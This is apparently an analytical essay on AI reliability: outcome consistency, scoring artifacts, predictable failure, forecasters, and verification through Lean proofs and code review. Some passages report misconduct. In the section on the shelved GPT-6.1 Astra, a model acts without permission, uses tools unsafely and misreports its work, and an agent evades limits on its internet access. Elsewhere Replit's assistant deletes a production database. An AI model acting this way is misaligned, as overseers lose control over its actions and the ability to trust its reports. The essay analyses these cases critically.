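A model is at this minimum when it has the same chance of success on every task, as model B does. At 60 per cent accuracy, stability can range from B's 0.04 to the perfect score of model A, which always solves the same problems. At 99 per cent the range is very narrow, so a very accurate model must give steady results, however it works internally. The same algebra applies to rewording if p is the share of acceptable wordings of a question that the model answers correctly.

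The result is symmetrical, so a model that fails 99 per cent of the time must also be stable. A gain in accuracy can also reduce stability. If the engineer replaced model A with a model that solved each problem on 90 per cent of attempts, accuracy would rise from 60 to 90 per cent, but outcome consistency would fall from 1 to 0.64. She could no longer be sure that a model that had solved a problem once would solve it again.

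The bound limits how often results change, but it doesn't help anyone identify the failures. The accuracy also has to be measured on tasks like the engineer's. A model that is 99 per cent accurate on small trusses could be only 60 per cent accurate on large ones, where the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

Rabanser and colleagues anticipate the objection that capable enough models will also be reliable. They grant that a perfectly accurate model would be perfectly consistent, just as a perfectly accurate classifier would be perfectly fair because no group could suffer more errors than another. But they call the point "practically vacuous" because the best current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks for agents, and researchers keep setting harder tasks as models improve.

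"Vacuous" seems too strong, since the bound already rules out much instability at a 90 per cent success rate. The point about harder tasks also applies better to benchmarks than to users. If a firm uses a model only to sort invoices, the invoices do not get harder when a new benchmark is published, and a model that improves from 90 to 99 per cent on them must end up consistent. But people tend to give a more capable assistant harder work. If the firm moves on to contract disputes, on which the model succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the lower limit on outcome consistency drops to 0.16.

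### Instability that comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from faulty scoring rather than from the models. A scoring program may look for an answer in one exact form and mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. In many multiple-choice tests, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and takes the most probable one as the model's choice, which may not be what the model would have written.

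One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve versions of the instructions for each question. The researchers scored the answers with the usual programs where they could, and also had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under the usual scoring, depending on the instructions. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, and it fell to half a point with the judge. Among the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings that different instructions produced rose from about 0.30 to 0.92 when the judge did the scoring. On a mathematics benchmark, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, the program and the judge gave similarly stable results.

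This is good evidence that crude scoring can greatly exaggerate instability. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) adds some support. It describes a method that scores each multiple-choice option by its best paraphrase instead of one fixed phrasing. The method narrowed the score gaps under study, but only by 1.5 to 2.5 points on ARC and 0.3 to 1.2 on another test.

But average accuracy can stay the same while individual results change. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, and on 27 per cent of the questions overall, at least one of the twelve versions changed whether the answer was correct. This happened on 14 per cent of the questions from ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2 averaged about 90 per cent, and on 48 per cent of those from GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions. Hua and colleagues interpret the human marking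 as showing that the instructions have minimal impact. The answers did agree well across versions overall, and a single deviation in twelve was enough to put a question in the 27 per cent. But someone who asks a question once, with one version, cannot tell whether it is one of those where the result changes.

Hua and colleagues also tested less than the engineer did. They varied the instructions and the answer format but left the content of the question unchanged, while she changed the description of the problem itself. Better scoring could show that a model understands many ways of asking for an answer without showing that it will solve a reworded problem.

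The judge is also a language model, so its verdicts may depend on wording too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items with two sets of instructions that asked for the same decision. They ran each version twice so that they could subtract a judge's disagreement between identical runs from its disagreement between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, most when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared each of two judges' majority verdicts on ten questions under two sets of instructions. One judge's verdicts matched on eight questions and the other's on seven.

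These findings weaken the case for using a model as the judge, but they don't overturn the result for Gemma-2. The judges in *Flaw or Artifact?* were given the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it, which is easier than rating a summary. A second judge gave almost the same scores on ARC-Challenge, and human marks agreed closely with the judge's. An error in Bellibatlu and colleagues' own benchmark also supports the other side. They had to withdraw an earlier version, partly because one set of instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated every judge's disagreement.

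### Small failure rates in long tasks

An agent that is highly accurate on single steps may be much less accurate on a long task. Suppose a task has 70 steps, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, and one failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is 0.99⁷⁰, or just under 50 per cent. The bound guarantees an outcome consistency of at least 0.96 on each step, but it guarantees no stability on the whole task, so an agent could be consistent on short tasks and still be erratic on long ones.

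Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, object to applying this calculation to the text that models write. The usual version gives every word fragment the same chance of error, which makes a mistake almost certain in any long answer. They argue that only 5 to 10 per cent of fragments involve a real decision and that the rest are nearly certain given enough context. If each of 1,000 fragments had a 1 per cent chance of error, a model would almost never avoid a mistake. If only 50 of them carried that risk, it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time.

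This works because most of the steps are safer than the calculation assumed. Uneven risk alone doesn't help. If the agent's 70 steps fail 1 per cent of the time on average, but all the risk falls on seven steps that each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance of success is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, slightly worse than if the risk were spread evenly.

For the same average failure rate per step, an agent completes more long tasks when its failures occur together. Suppose that on nine tasks in ten the agent never fails a step, and that on the tenth it fails each step 10 per cent of the time. The average failure rate per step is still 1 per cent, but the agent now completes about 90 per cent of the tasks. It is also very stable, because it almost always succeeds on the same nine and almost always fails on the tenth. If the bad runs instead came at random, whatever the task, it would still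 complete about 90 per cent, but its outcome consistency would be only about 0.64. Multiplying the success rates of single steps can therefore badly understate success on long tasks, and whether the agent is also stable depends on whether the bad runs fall on the same tasks. An agent that repairs its own mistakes would exceed the calculated success rate in either case. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors build up over long tasks as an open question.

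Arbuzov and colleagues think that in a limited field of work, such as reviewing contracts under one country's law, failures fall into a few recurring kinds that developers can fix one by one. They cite tests in which two types of error made up about 86 per cent of the failures in programs that 14 models wrote. One of the two was the assertion error, which a program typically produces when its output fails a check. A user who knows that most failures are of this type knows that the failing programs gave wrong results, but cannot tell in advance which programs will fail. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a few kinds of failure still needs a direct test, and that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of difficult decisions grows with the length of the task.

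## The view that foreseeable failure is a separate condition of reliance

High accuracy limits how often a model's results can change, but it doesn't show which tasks the model will fail. Some researchers think users need to know that before they rely on a model, even a very accurate one. Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system whose failures people can predict to one that rarely fails but does so without warning. If they are right, a less accurate model can be the better one to rely on when its failures are easier to predict.

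Suppose the engineer has 100 truss problems and a choice of two assistants. The first fails on all 20 trusses with more than six supports and solves the other 80. The second fails on only five problems, which have nothing in common. If she uses the first and solves the 20 large trusses herself, all 100 answers will be right. If she uses the second, five answers will be wrong, and she would have to check all 100 to find them. The first assistant is better if a wrong answer could bring down a bridge. If a wrong answer would waste only a few minutes, the second is better because it saves her from solving 20 problems by hand. So the view is most convincing where errors have serious consequences.

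### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

Rabanser and colleagues take the view from safety-critical engineering, which deals with systems whose failure can kill people. Some of the field's rules concern stability, such as the US aviation regulator's requirement that flight-critical software run deterministically, so that the same input always has the same effect. Other practices concern foreseeability. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, and designers often add a safe mode that the system enters when uncertainty passes a threshold.

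The same group explains the benefit in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which it sent to the US standards agency. Two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails on "a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" and the other fails on different tasks from run to run. Only the first agent's failures allow targeted mitigation. A firm can keep that agent away from those tasks or give them to a person. A developer can also look for a shared cause, fix it, and test the fix on similar tasks. With the second agent, the firm doesn't know which tasks to withhold, and a developer who fixes one failure has little reason to expect the others to disappear.

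"Identifiable" is the more important of the two adjectives in that phrase. A fixed set of failures doesn't help the engineer with new problems if nobody can find what the failures have in common. But if an assistant is erratic only on large trusses, she can avoid using it for those, even though its failures on them aren't fixed.

Engineers can often foresee what kind of failure will happen without foreseeing when. An airline doesn't know on which flight an engine will fail, but it knows that engines do fail, so its pilots train to fly on the remaining one. This works because an engine failure is obvious when it happens. A language model typically fails by giving a wrong answer that looks right, so a user who knows that such failures occur still doesn't know when to respond.

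Safety-critical engineering also depends on failure rates. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but this target doesn't predict when an error will occur. The tradition therefore supports two ways of making a system fit for use: foreseeing its failures and making them extremely rare.

### Models without a safe range

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known study of whether language models fail in expected ways. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, which were much weaker than current ones. They were ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the open scientific project BigScience. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text. Developers had modified the others, for example by training them to follow instructions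 or to produce answers that people rated highly.

The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions, and transformed information, such as by rewriting an agenda. Zhou and colleagues worded every task in 15 natural ways, set the temperature to zero and collected about 4.2 million answers. They also estimated how hard people would expect each task to be, using the number of carries for sums, for example, and the number of letters for anagrams. They converted these measures to a common scale, the percentage of people whom others would expect to fail.

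Larger and shaped models gave more right answers, and shaped models were also less sensitive to wording. Accuracy fell as tasks became harder for people, so human difficulty partly predicted where the models would fail. But there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could rely on the models to be right. The one exception was the easier science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. No LLaMA model reached 60 per cent accuracy on the easiest tasks, after correcting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on tasks of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Zhou and colleagues describe people who see a model add 50-digit numbers, start using it as a calculator, and then find that it fails at "Add 3913 and 92".

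The study also counted avoidant replies, which included refusals, evasions and text that did not answer the question. Avoidance fell sharply from the raw models to the shaped ones and almost vanished in GPT-4, but wrong answers replaced much of it. In the models that still avoided questions, avoidance rarely increased with difficulty.

Much of the early models' avoidance was output that nobody could interpret as an answer, so it isn't evidence that they could recognize their limits. When shaped models avoided a question, they more often said that they didn't know, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. Still, nonsense is a useful warning. An engineer designing a bridge won't use a paragraph about the weather, but she may well use a plausible wrong value for a force.

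The word "reliable" in the study's title covers both stability and foreseeability, which moved in opposite directions in shaped models. These models were more competent than raw ones and more stable under rewording. But they were less foreseeable, because fewer of their failures came with a warning and their successes were less closely related to how difficult humans find a task.

The study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and the evidence from later work is mixed. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions where scientific knowledge was still changing or that required Bayesian reasoning, such as revising the risk of a disease after a test result. A teacher could set both kinds aside, as the engineer does with large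 trusses. However, the researchers found this pattern after seeing the errors, so they would have to predict errors on new questions to confirm it.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models with a stricter measure that covered ten closely related prompts instead of one. On one type of instruction, GPT-5's score fell from 96 per cent to 88 under this measure, while the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83 to 40. This suggests that competence can bring stability, but that stability doesn't help users find the prompts on which GPT-5 still fails.

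Models' own warning signs may even get worse in one respect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that larger models started their answers with fewer gaps in knowledge but deteriorated more as the answers went on. After a model made something up, its measured uncertainty dropped back within one word fragment, although the risk of another fabrication lasted much longer. In these confident stretches, a common alarm that checks whether a model's sampled answers differ in meaning went off about 30 per cent less often, even though they contained nearly four times as many fabrications. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its main figures come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

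Some failures are much easier to notice. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models on medical assessment, with three runs each, and found that several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed to complete it on at least one run. It concludes that consistency across runs, more than accuracy, determined which models were usable. That is fair for a teacher who wants the job done the first time. This instability does give a warning, though, because anyone can see that a run hasn't finished and start it again.

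Developers can also train a model to give warnings. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests a method that gives small models a fixed reward for a fallback, 0.4 in one experiment. If a right answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong answer received 0, a model would maximise its expected reward by falling back whenever its chance of success was below 40 per cent. The rival method in the study combines a reward for accuracy with one for honest confidence, measured by the Brier score. In one training run on competition mathematics, the Brier score generally kept improving, while accuracy peaked early and then declined. Better warnings are not a substitute for competence, because a model that failed every problem and predicted every failure would have a perfect Brier score.

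### Forecasting success on single tasks

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and others had already turned the view into a research programme in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They argue that a general-purpose model has no full specification for engineers to verify it against, and that nobody needs it to work on every input. A more practical aim is to know which inputs it will work on. They therefore propose a second system, called a forecaster, that predicts whether the model will succeed. The forecast can come before the model starts, so it can help the engineer decide which problems to give the model.

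The paper illustrates this with six self-driving cars that all perform at 62.5 per cent on average. One car gets worse as the road becomes more winding and another as fog thickens, so a passenger could check a map or the weather before deciding whether to set out. Two more depend on both conditions. To predict how the last two will perform, a forecaster would need to find a more complicated pattern, which may not exist.

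The paper argues that the field should give predictability priority over performance. The car example can't establish this, because the cars all perform equally well. It shows only that the more predictable system is better when performance is equal, which few people would deny. The example of the two assistants, one with 80 foreseeable successes and the other with 95 unpredictable ones, does support giving predictability priority, but only when errors have serious consequences.

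Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built forecasters of this kind for language models. They wrote 18 scales, running from 0 to 5 and above, that rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. One scale measures how unusual the question is, and another measures how much material it contains. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

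Next, 15 language models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demand levels 2 and 1 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5 per cent of them correctly. Questions in OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, often demand level 4 or 5, and the model scored 13.3 per cent. Both benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so someone who knew only that the model was "good at mathematics" would have badly mispredicted its score on one of them.

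The researchers trained a simple statistical program on each model's past results to forecast its results on single questions. The program used the demand ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compared it with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a program that used a numerical summary of the question's words. The table gives each forecaster's discrimination, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

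| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Trained language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Average accuracy alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The forecasts from demand ratings were also well calibrated. The predicted probabilities differed from actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

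These results show that the failures of language models are partly foreseeable, even on unfamiliar material, but forecasts would still miss many of them. Suppose an assistant fails 20 of the engineer's 100 problems, and she withholds the 20 that the forecaster rates worst. If the ratings of the problems it solves and those it fails follow two bell curves of equal width, a forecaster with a discrimination of 0.84 would catch about 11 of the 20 failures. The 80 problems she hands over would still contain about nine, an error rate of 11 per cent instead of 20. At a discrimination of 0.75, the rate would be about 14 per cent. She could reduce it further by withholding more problems, but she would have to do more of the work herself.

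OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate model, but its performance was harder to forecast than GPT-4o's. It answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-4o. On new benchmarks, the forecasts' discrimination was 0.71 for o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. The researchers think one reason is that too few questions were hard enough to challenge the best models, so the gap may reflect the benchmarks more than o1 itself.

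Ratings of demand also have a limit that more questions wouldn't remove. When the engineer swapped two sentences and renamed the supports, the problem still required the same reasoning and knowledge. A forecaster that works from those demands should give both versions the same chance of success, so it could not have predicted the failure on the second. It could have shown her that the assistant solves only four in five such problems, and she might then have checked the first answer too.

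### Acting on a known success rate

People often rely on things whose individual failures nobody can foresee. If a drug relieves migraine in six patients out of ten, and no test can tell which six, a doctor can still be right to prescribe it and a patient to take it. If a measured success rate can justify relying on the drug, it should sometimes justify relying on a language model, in which case foreseeable failure is not a condition of reliance.

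The objection is correct about the drug, but it depends on several features of that case. The patient has only one migraine to treat, and acts on evidence from many similar patients. If the drug fails, he loses little, provided its side effects are mild. He will also notice that his head still hurts and can try something else. By contrast, a miscalculated force in a truss has no noticeable effect until the bridge carries a load.

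When a firm has a large volume of similar work, errors can average out. If a model sorts 10,000 invoices with 99 per cent accuracy and its errors are independent, the firm can expect about 100 mistakes and will usually have between 80 and 120. It can set money aside for them without knowing which invoices they will affect. But the errors may not be independent. In the genetics study, different families of models gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. If a supplier changes its invoice layout and the model misreads the new layout, it may misread every invoice that uses it. Errors on thousands of invoices could then occur together instead of averaging out.

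Reliance also requires a limit on the damage a failure can do. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An average success rate would count that as one failure, the same as a misspelt variable name. They keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time could still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent.

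A known success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. An assistant might solve 95 per cent of small trusses and 20 per cent of large ones. If four in five of the engineer's problems are small, its success rate is 80 per cent. If her firm wins a contract for larger bridges and half the problems are now large, the rate falls to 57.5 per cent, although the assistant hasn't changed. Someone who knew that the assistant usually fails on large trusses would expect this, while someone who knew only the overall rate would find out from the errors or from regular checks on a random sample.

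The model also has to stay the same, and a user may not know when it changes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for a warmer manner raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average across four tests, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. A firm that measured its assistant's success rate before such an update would be relying on the wrong figure afterwards, and might notice only a friendlier tone.

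Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay about their research on agents, consider whether people could tolerate a 1 per cent error rate even if the errors were completely unpredictable. They answer that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be 99.9 to 99.999 per cent accurate before unpredictability stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. Over 10,000 tasks, 99.9 per cent accuracy means ten expected failures, and 99.999 per cent means about a one-in-ten chance of a single failure. Whatever the exact threshold, they concede that a high enough success rate can replace foreseeability. How high it must be depends on the damage a failure would do.

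Competence and predictability are also more closely related than the objection suggests. When the engineer learns that her assistant solves all the small trusses and none of the large ones, she replaces one success rate, 80 per cent, with two more useful ones. Medical researchers do the same when they look for a marker that separates the patients a drug will help from those it won't. Failure becomes more foreseeable as people find groups of tasks that they can recognise in advance and that have very different success rates. Until someone finds such groups, a user has only the overall rate, which may be all she needs when the tasks are numerous, similar and low-stakes.

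### Uses that call for variety

Predictability can also seem undesirable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a writing assistant that told the same story every time would be useless. Someone who asks for 20 names for a new café hopes for a few she wouldn't have thought of.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that people can predict whether an output will be good without predicting the output itself. In its example, a company hopes a model will write a surprising marketing speech, but wants to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and persuade the audience. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* makes a similar distinction for diagnosis, where a model may describe a client's condition in different words each time but should reach the same conclusion from the same symptoms.

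This answers the objection where the user needs every output to meet some standard, but brainstorming often has no such standard. If 15 of the 20 café names are dreadful, the owner crosses them out in a few seconds. She doesn't need to have foreseen which names would be bad, because she recognises a bad one as soon as she reads it and loses nothing by reading it. Those two conditions seldom both hold for a diagnosis or a truss.

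### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without human help, according to reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report. But it did worse than its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on tests of whether it did what people wanted. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. OpenAI gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte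 de lansare*.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes what went wrong in the tests. The model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking for permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. (A different internal model was responsible for an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access.)

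Both problems undermine the methods for managing foreseeable failures. If the engineer gives an agent only the small trusses, knowing that it fails on large ones protects her only if it leaves those alone. If it changes a large truss and then reports that it didn't, she also loses the warning that would have sent her to check.

The case is weaker evidence about foreseeability itself. These accounts don't cover how often the model overstepped its limits or whether anyone could have predicted when it would. An agent that ignored its limits every time would be perfectly foreseeable and still unfit for release. The decision does show that OpenAI treated staying within scope as a separate requirement, which greater capability could not offset.

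Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls laziness, the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, but that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. An agent that has learned to work around obstacles may treat a refused permission much like a missing file, even though the refusal is deliberate.

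## The view that checking outputs can replace predictability

Predicting where a model will fail saves its user from checking every answer, but if checking is easy enough, she may not need the prediction. Someone who can't remember which key opens her shed can try each one in the lock. On this view, the user relies on the check, and the model only has to produce an answer that passes it, which an erratic model can do if it is sometimes right.

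Hägele and colleagues, who separated models' constant mistakes from their erratic ones, observe that rerunning a failed task often fixes the error. With a dependable check, the engineer would have rejected the assistant's wrong answer to the reworded truss problem and run the problem again, so the failure would have been a minor nuisance.

### What several tries can achieve

If a perfect checker picks out the right answers, model B, which has a 0.6 probability of solving each task on each try, succeeds on 99 per cent of tasks within five tries. A user who stops at the first answer that passes needs about 1.7 tries on average. Model A always fails the same 40 tasks in 100, so extra tries do not help, and the checker can only keep its 40 wrong answers from being used.

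Without a checker, a user can take the most common answer across several runs, which is called majority voting. If B's wrong answers to a question are always the same, as on a yes-or-no question, a vote over five runs is right about 68 per cent of the time, and a vote over 25 runs about 85 per cent. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ, because the right one can then win with only two votes out of five. Voting doesn't improve A's accuracy, because A gives the same answer every time.

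Voting strengthens whatever tendency a model already has, including a tendency to be wrong. A model with a 90 per cent chance of solving each task in one half of a set and a 30 per cent chance in the other half has an average accuracy of 60 per cent. If its wrong answers agree, a majority vote over five tries will be right on 99 per cent of the easier tasks but only 16 per cent of the harder ones. Its overall accuracy will be 58 per cent, slightly worse than with a single try. If a perfect checker picked from the five tries instead, the model would succeed on about 92 per cent of the tasks.

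### What a check establishes

The engineer can check the assistant's forces fairly well herself. In a truss at rest, the forces at every joint must balance, and adding them up takes much less work than finding them. But if the assistant put a load on the wrong joint, its forces may still balance for that incorrect loading. She therefore has to check both that the assistant solved the right problem and that it solved it correctly.

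Formal proofs also need some human checking. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, even if its source is unpredictable. But it proves only the statement in the code, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. They are fast and use few resources, but a program can pass them all and still fail on an untested input. Tests can also reject correct programs, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified. Hua and colleagues found a similar scoring fault in question-answering benchmarks. Anyone who audits a coding benchmark therefore has to compare the tests with the task description as well as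 confirm that the tests run.

A checker that accepts wrong answers does more damage when a model gets many tries. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. If a user runs B until something passes, the accepted answer will be right 94 per cent of the time. On a problem that B has only a 5 per cent chance of solving, the accepted answer will be right about 34 per cent of the time, because B produces wrong answers that pass almost twice as often as it produces right ones. Allowing more tries makes the user more likely to get an accepted answer, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right. On very hard tasks, running a model until it passes will therefore often produce a wrong answer that the checker has failed to reject.

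Human review can catch errors that no one wrote a test for, such as a misunderstanding of what the customer wanted, but it is slow and reviewers get tired. Comparing repeated answers is the easiest check and needs no expert, but agreement shows only that the model tends to give that answer.

### When a check is worth its cost

Whether to check an output depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a model is 90 per cent accurate. A right output is worth 1 to its user, a wrong output that she accepts is worth −10, and an output she rejects is worth nothing. A check catches every error but uses up 0.2 of value. Suppose also that all the errors fall in one fifth of the tasks, which she can recognise in advance, so half of the outputs in that fifth are wrong.

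| What the user does | Average value per task |
|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 |
| Checks everything | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Checks only the risky fifth | 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.86 |
| Uses the model only on the other four fifths, without checks | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |

If she could neither check outputs nor recognise the risky tasks, her best choice would be not to use the model, which is worth 0. Recognising the risky tasks would then add 0.8. If she can check outputs, it adds only 0.16, because checking already protects her and recognising the risky tasks just saves her some checks. Checking therefore replaces most of the value of foreseeability, at least when each check takes this much effort.

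Checking is a much weaker substitute for predictability when each check costs more. If each check cost 0.8, checking everything would yield only 0.1, and she would do better to leave the risky fifth alone. The check also has to be reliable. At the original cost of 0.2, every 10% of errors missed lowers the average value by 0.1, so if the check caught fewer than 30% of errors, using the model would be worse than not using it.

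Checking everything can yield more with an erratic model than with a stable one. If the 10 per cent of errors fall at random on every run, she can rerun each rejected task until an output passes, which raises the yield from 0.7 to about 0.78. If the model always fails the same tasks, the extra runs and checks are wasted.

She should check an output whenever the expected loss from accepting it unchecked is greater than the cost of the check. With these figures, she should check whenever the chance of an error is above 2 per cent. To apply this rule task by task, she needs at least a rough idea of where errors are likely. Where checking is cheap and sound, it can replace predictability, but predictability still helps her decide where to check.

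### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that each selected result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts claim progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That is roughly 9 per cent of the problems posed.

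Mathematics is close to the best case for relying on checks. A model that fails on nine problems in ten could still advance the field if something reliably identified its successes. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it had the model write a Lean version of all ten results in an earlier, smaller release. In the October release, only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

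Checking found some errors within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. The withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean is good at catching errors like a wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

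Mathematicians had not checked all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't show that the error rate is low. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. By showing where the model tends to fail, such a list could also help mathematicians decide which unverified manuscripts to read first.

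Checking those manuscripts takes an expert's time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. An expert who can't follow a proof can't check it by reading it, even if the proof is correct.

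A confident tone also doesn't help a reader decide which proofs are worth checking. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten unpublished research problems. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI also tried the problems with an internal model. After consulting experts, it thought at least six of the model's solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon identified possible holes in at least one of those. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether solutions to such problems are correct without expert review.

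The results that do have Lean proofs are much better supported, though people still have to check that the code matches the claim. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the result stands, but the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof.

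A later dispute was more about what a result meant than about its proof. OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang-Mills theory, a mathematical framework underlying particle physics, in a 1,147-page manuscript. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, the outside assessments of the Yang-Mills material mostly checked that the Lean code matched the written claims. The post also objects that OpenAI described another part of the manuscript as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, although that part leaves out the Higgs field. If the objection is right, Lean couldn't have detected the error, because it lies in how OpenAI described the theorem.

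### Code that people cannot review fast enough

Software companies have long relied on a similar division of labour, in which one engineer submits a change as a pull request and another reviews it before it joins the main program. This works if reviewers can keep up with the changes being submitted.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where code review stopped keeping up with code production. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5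 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

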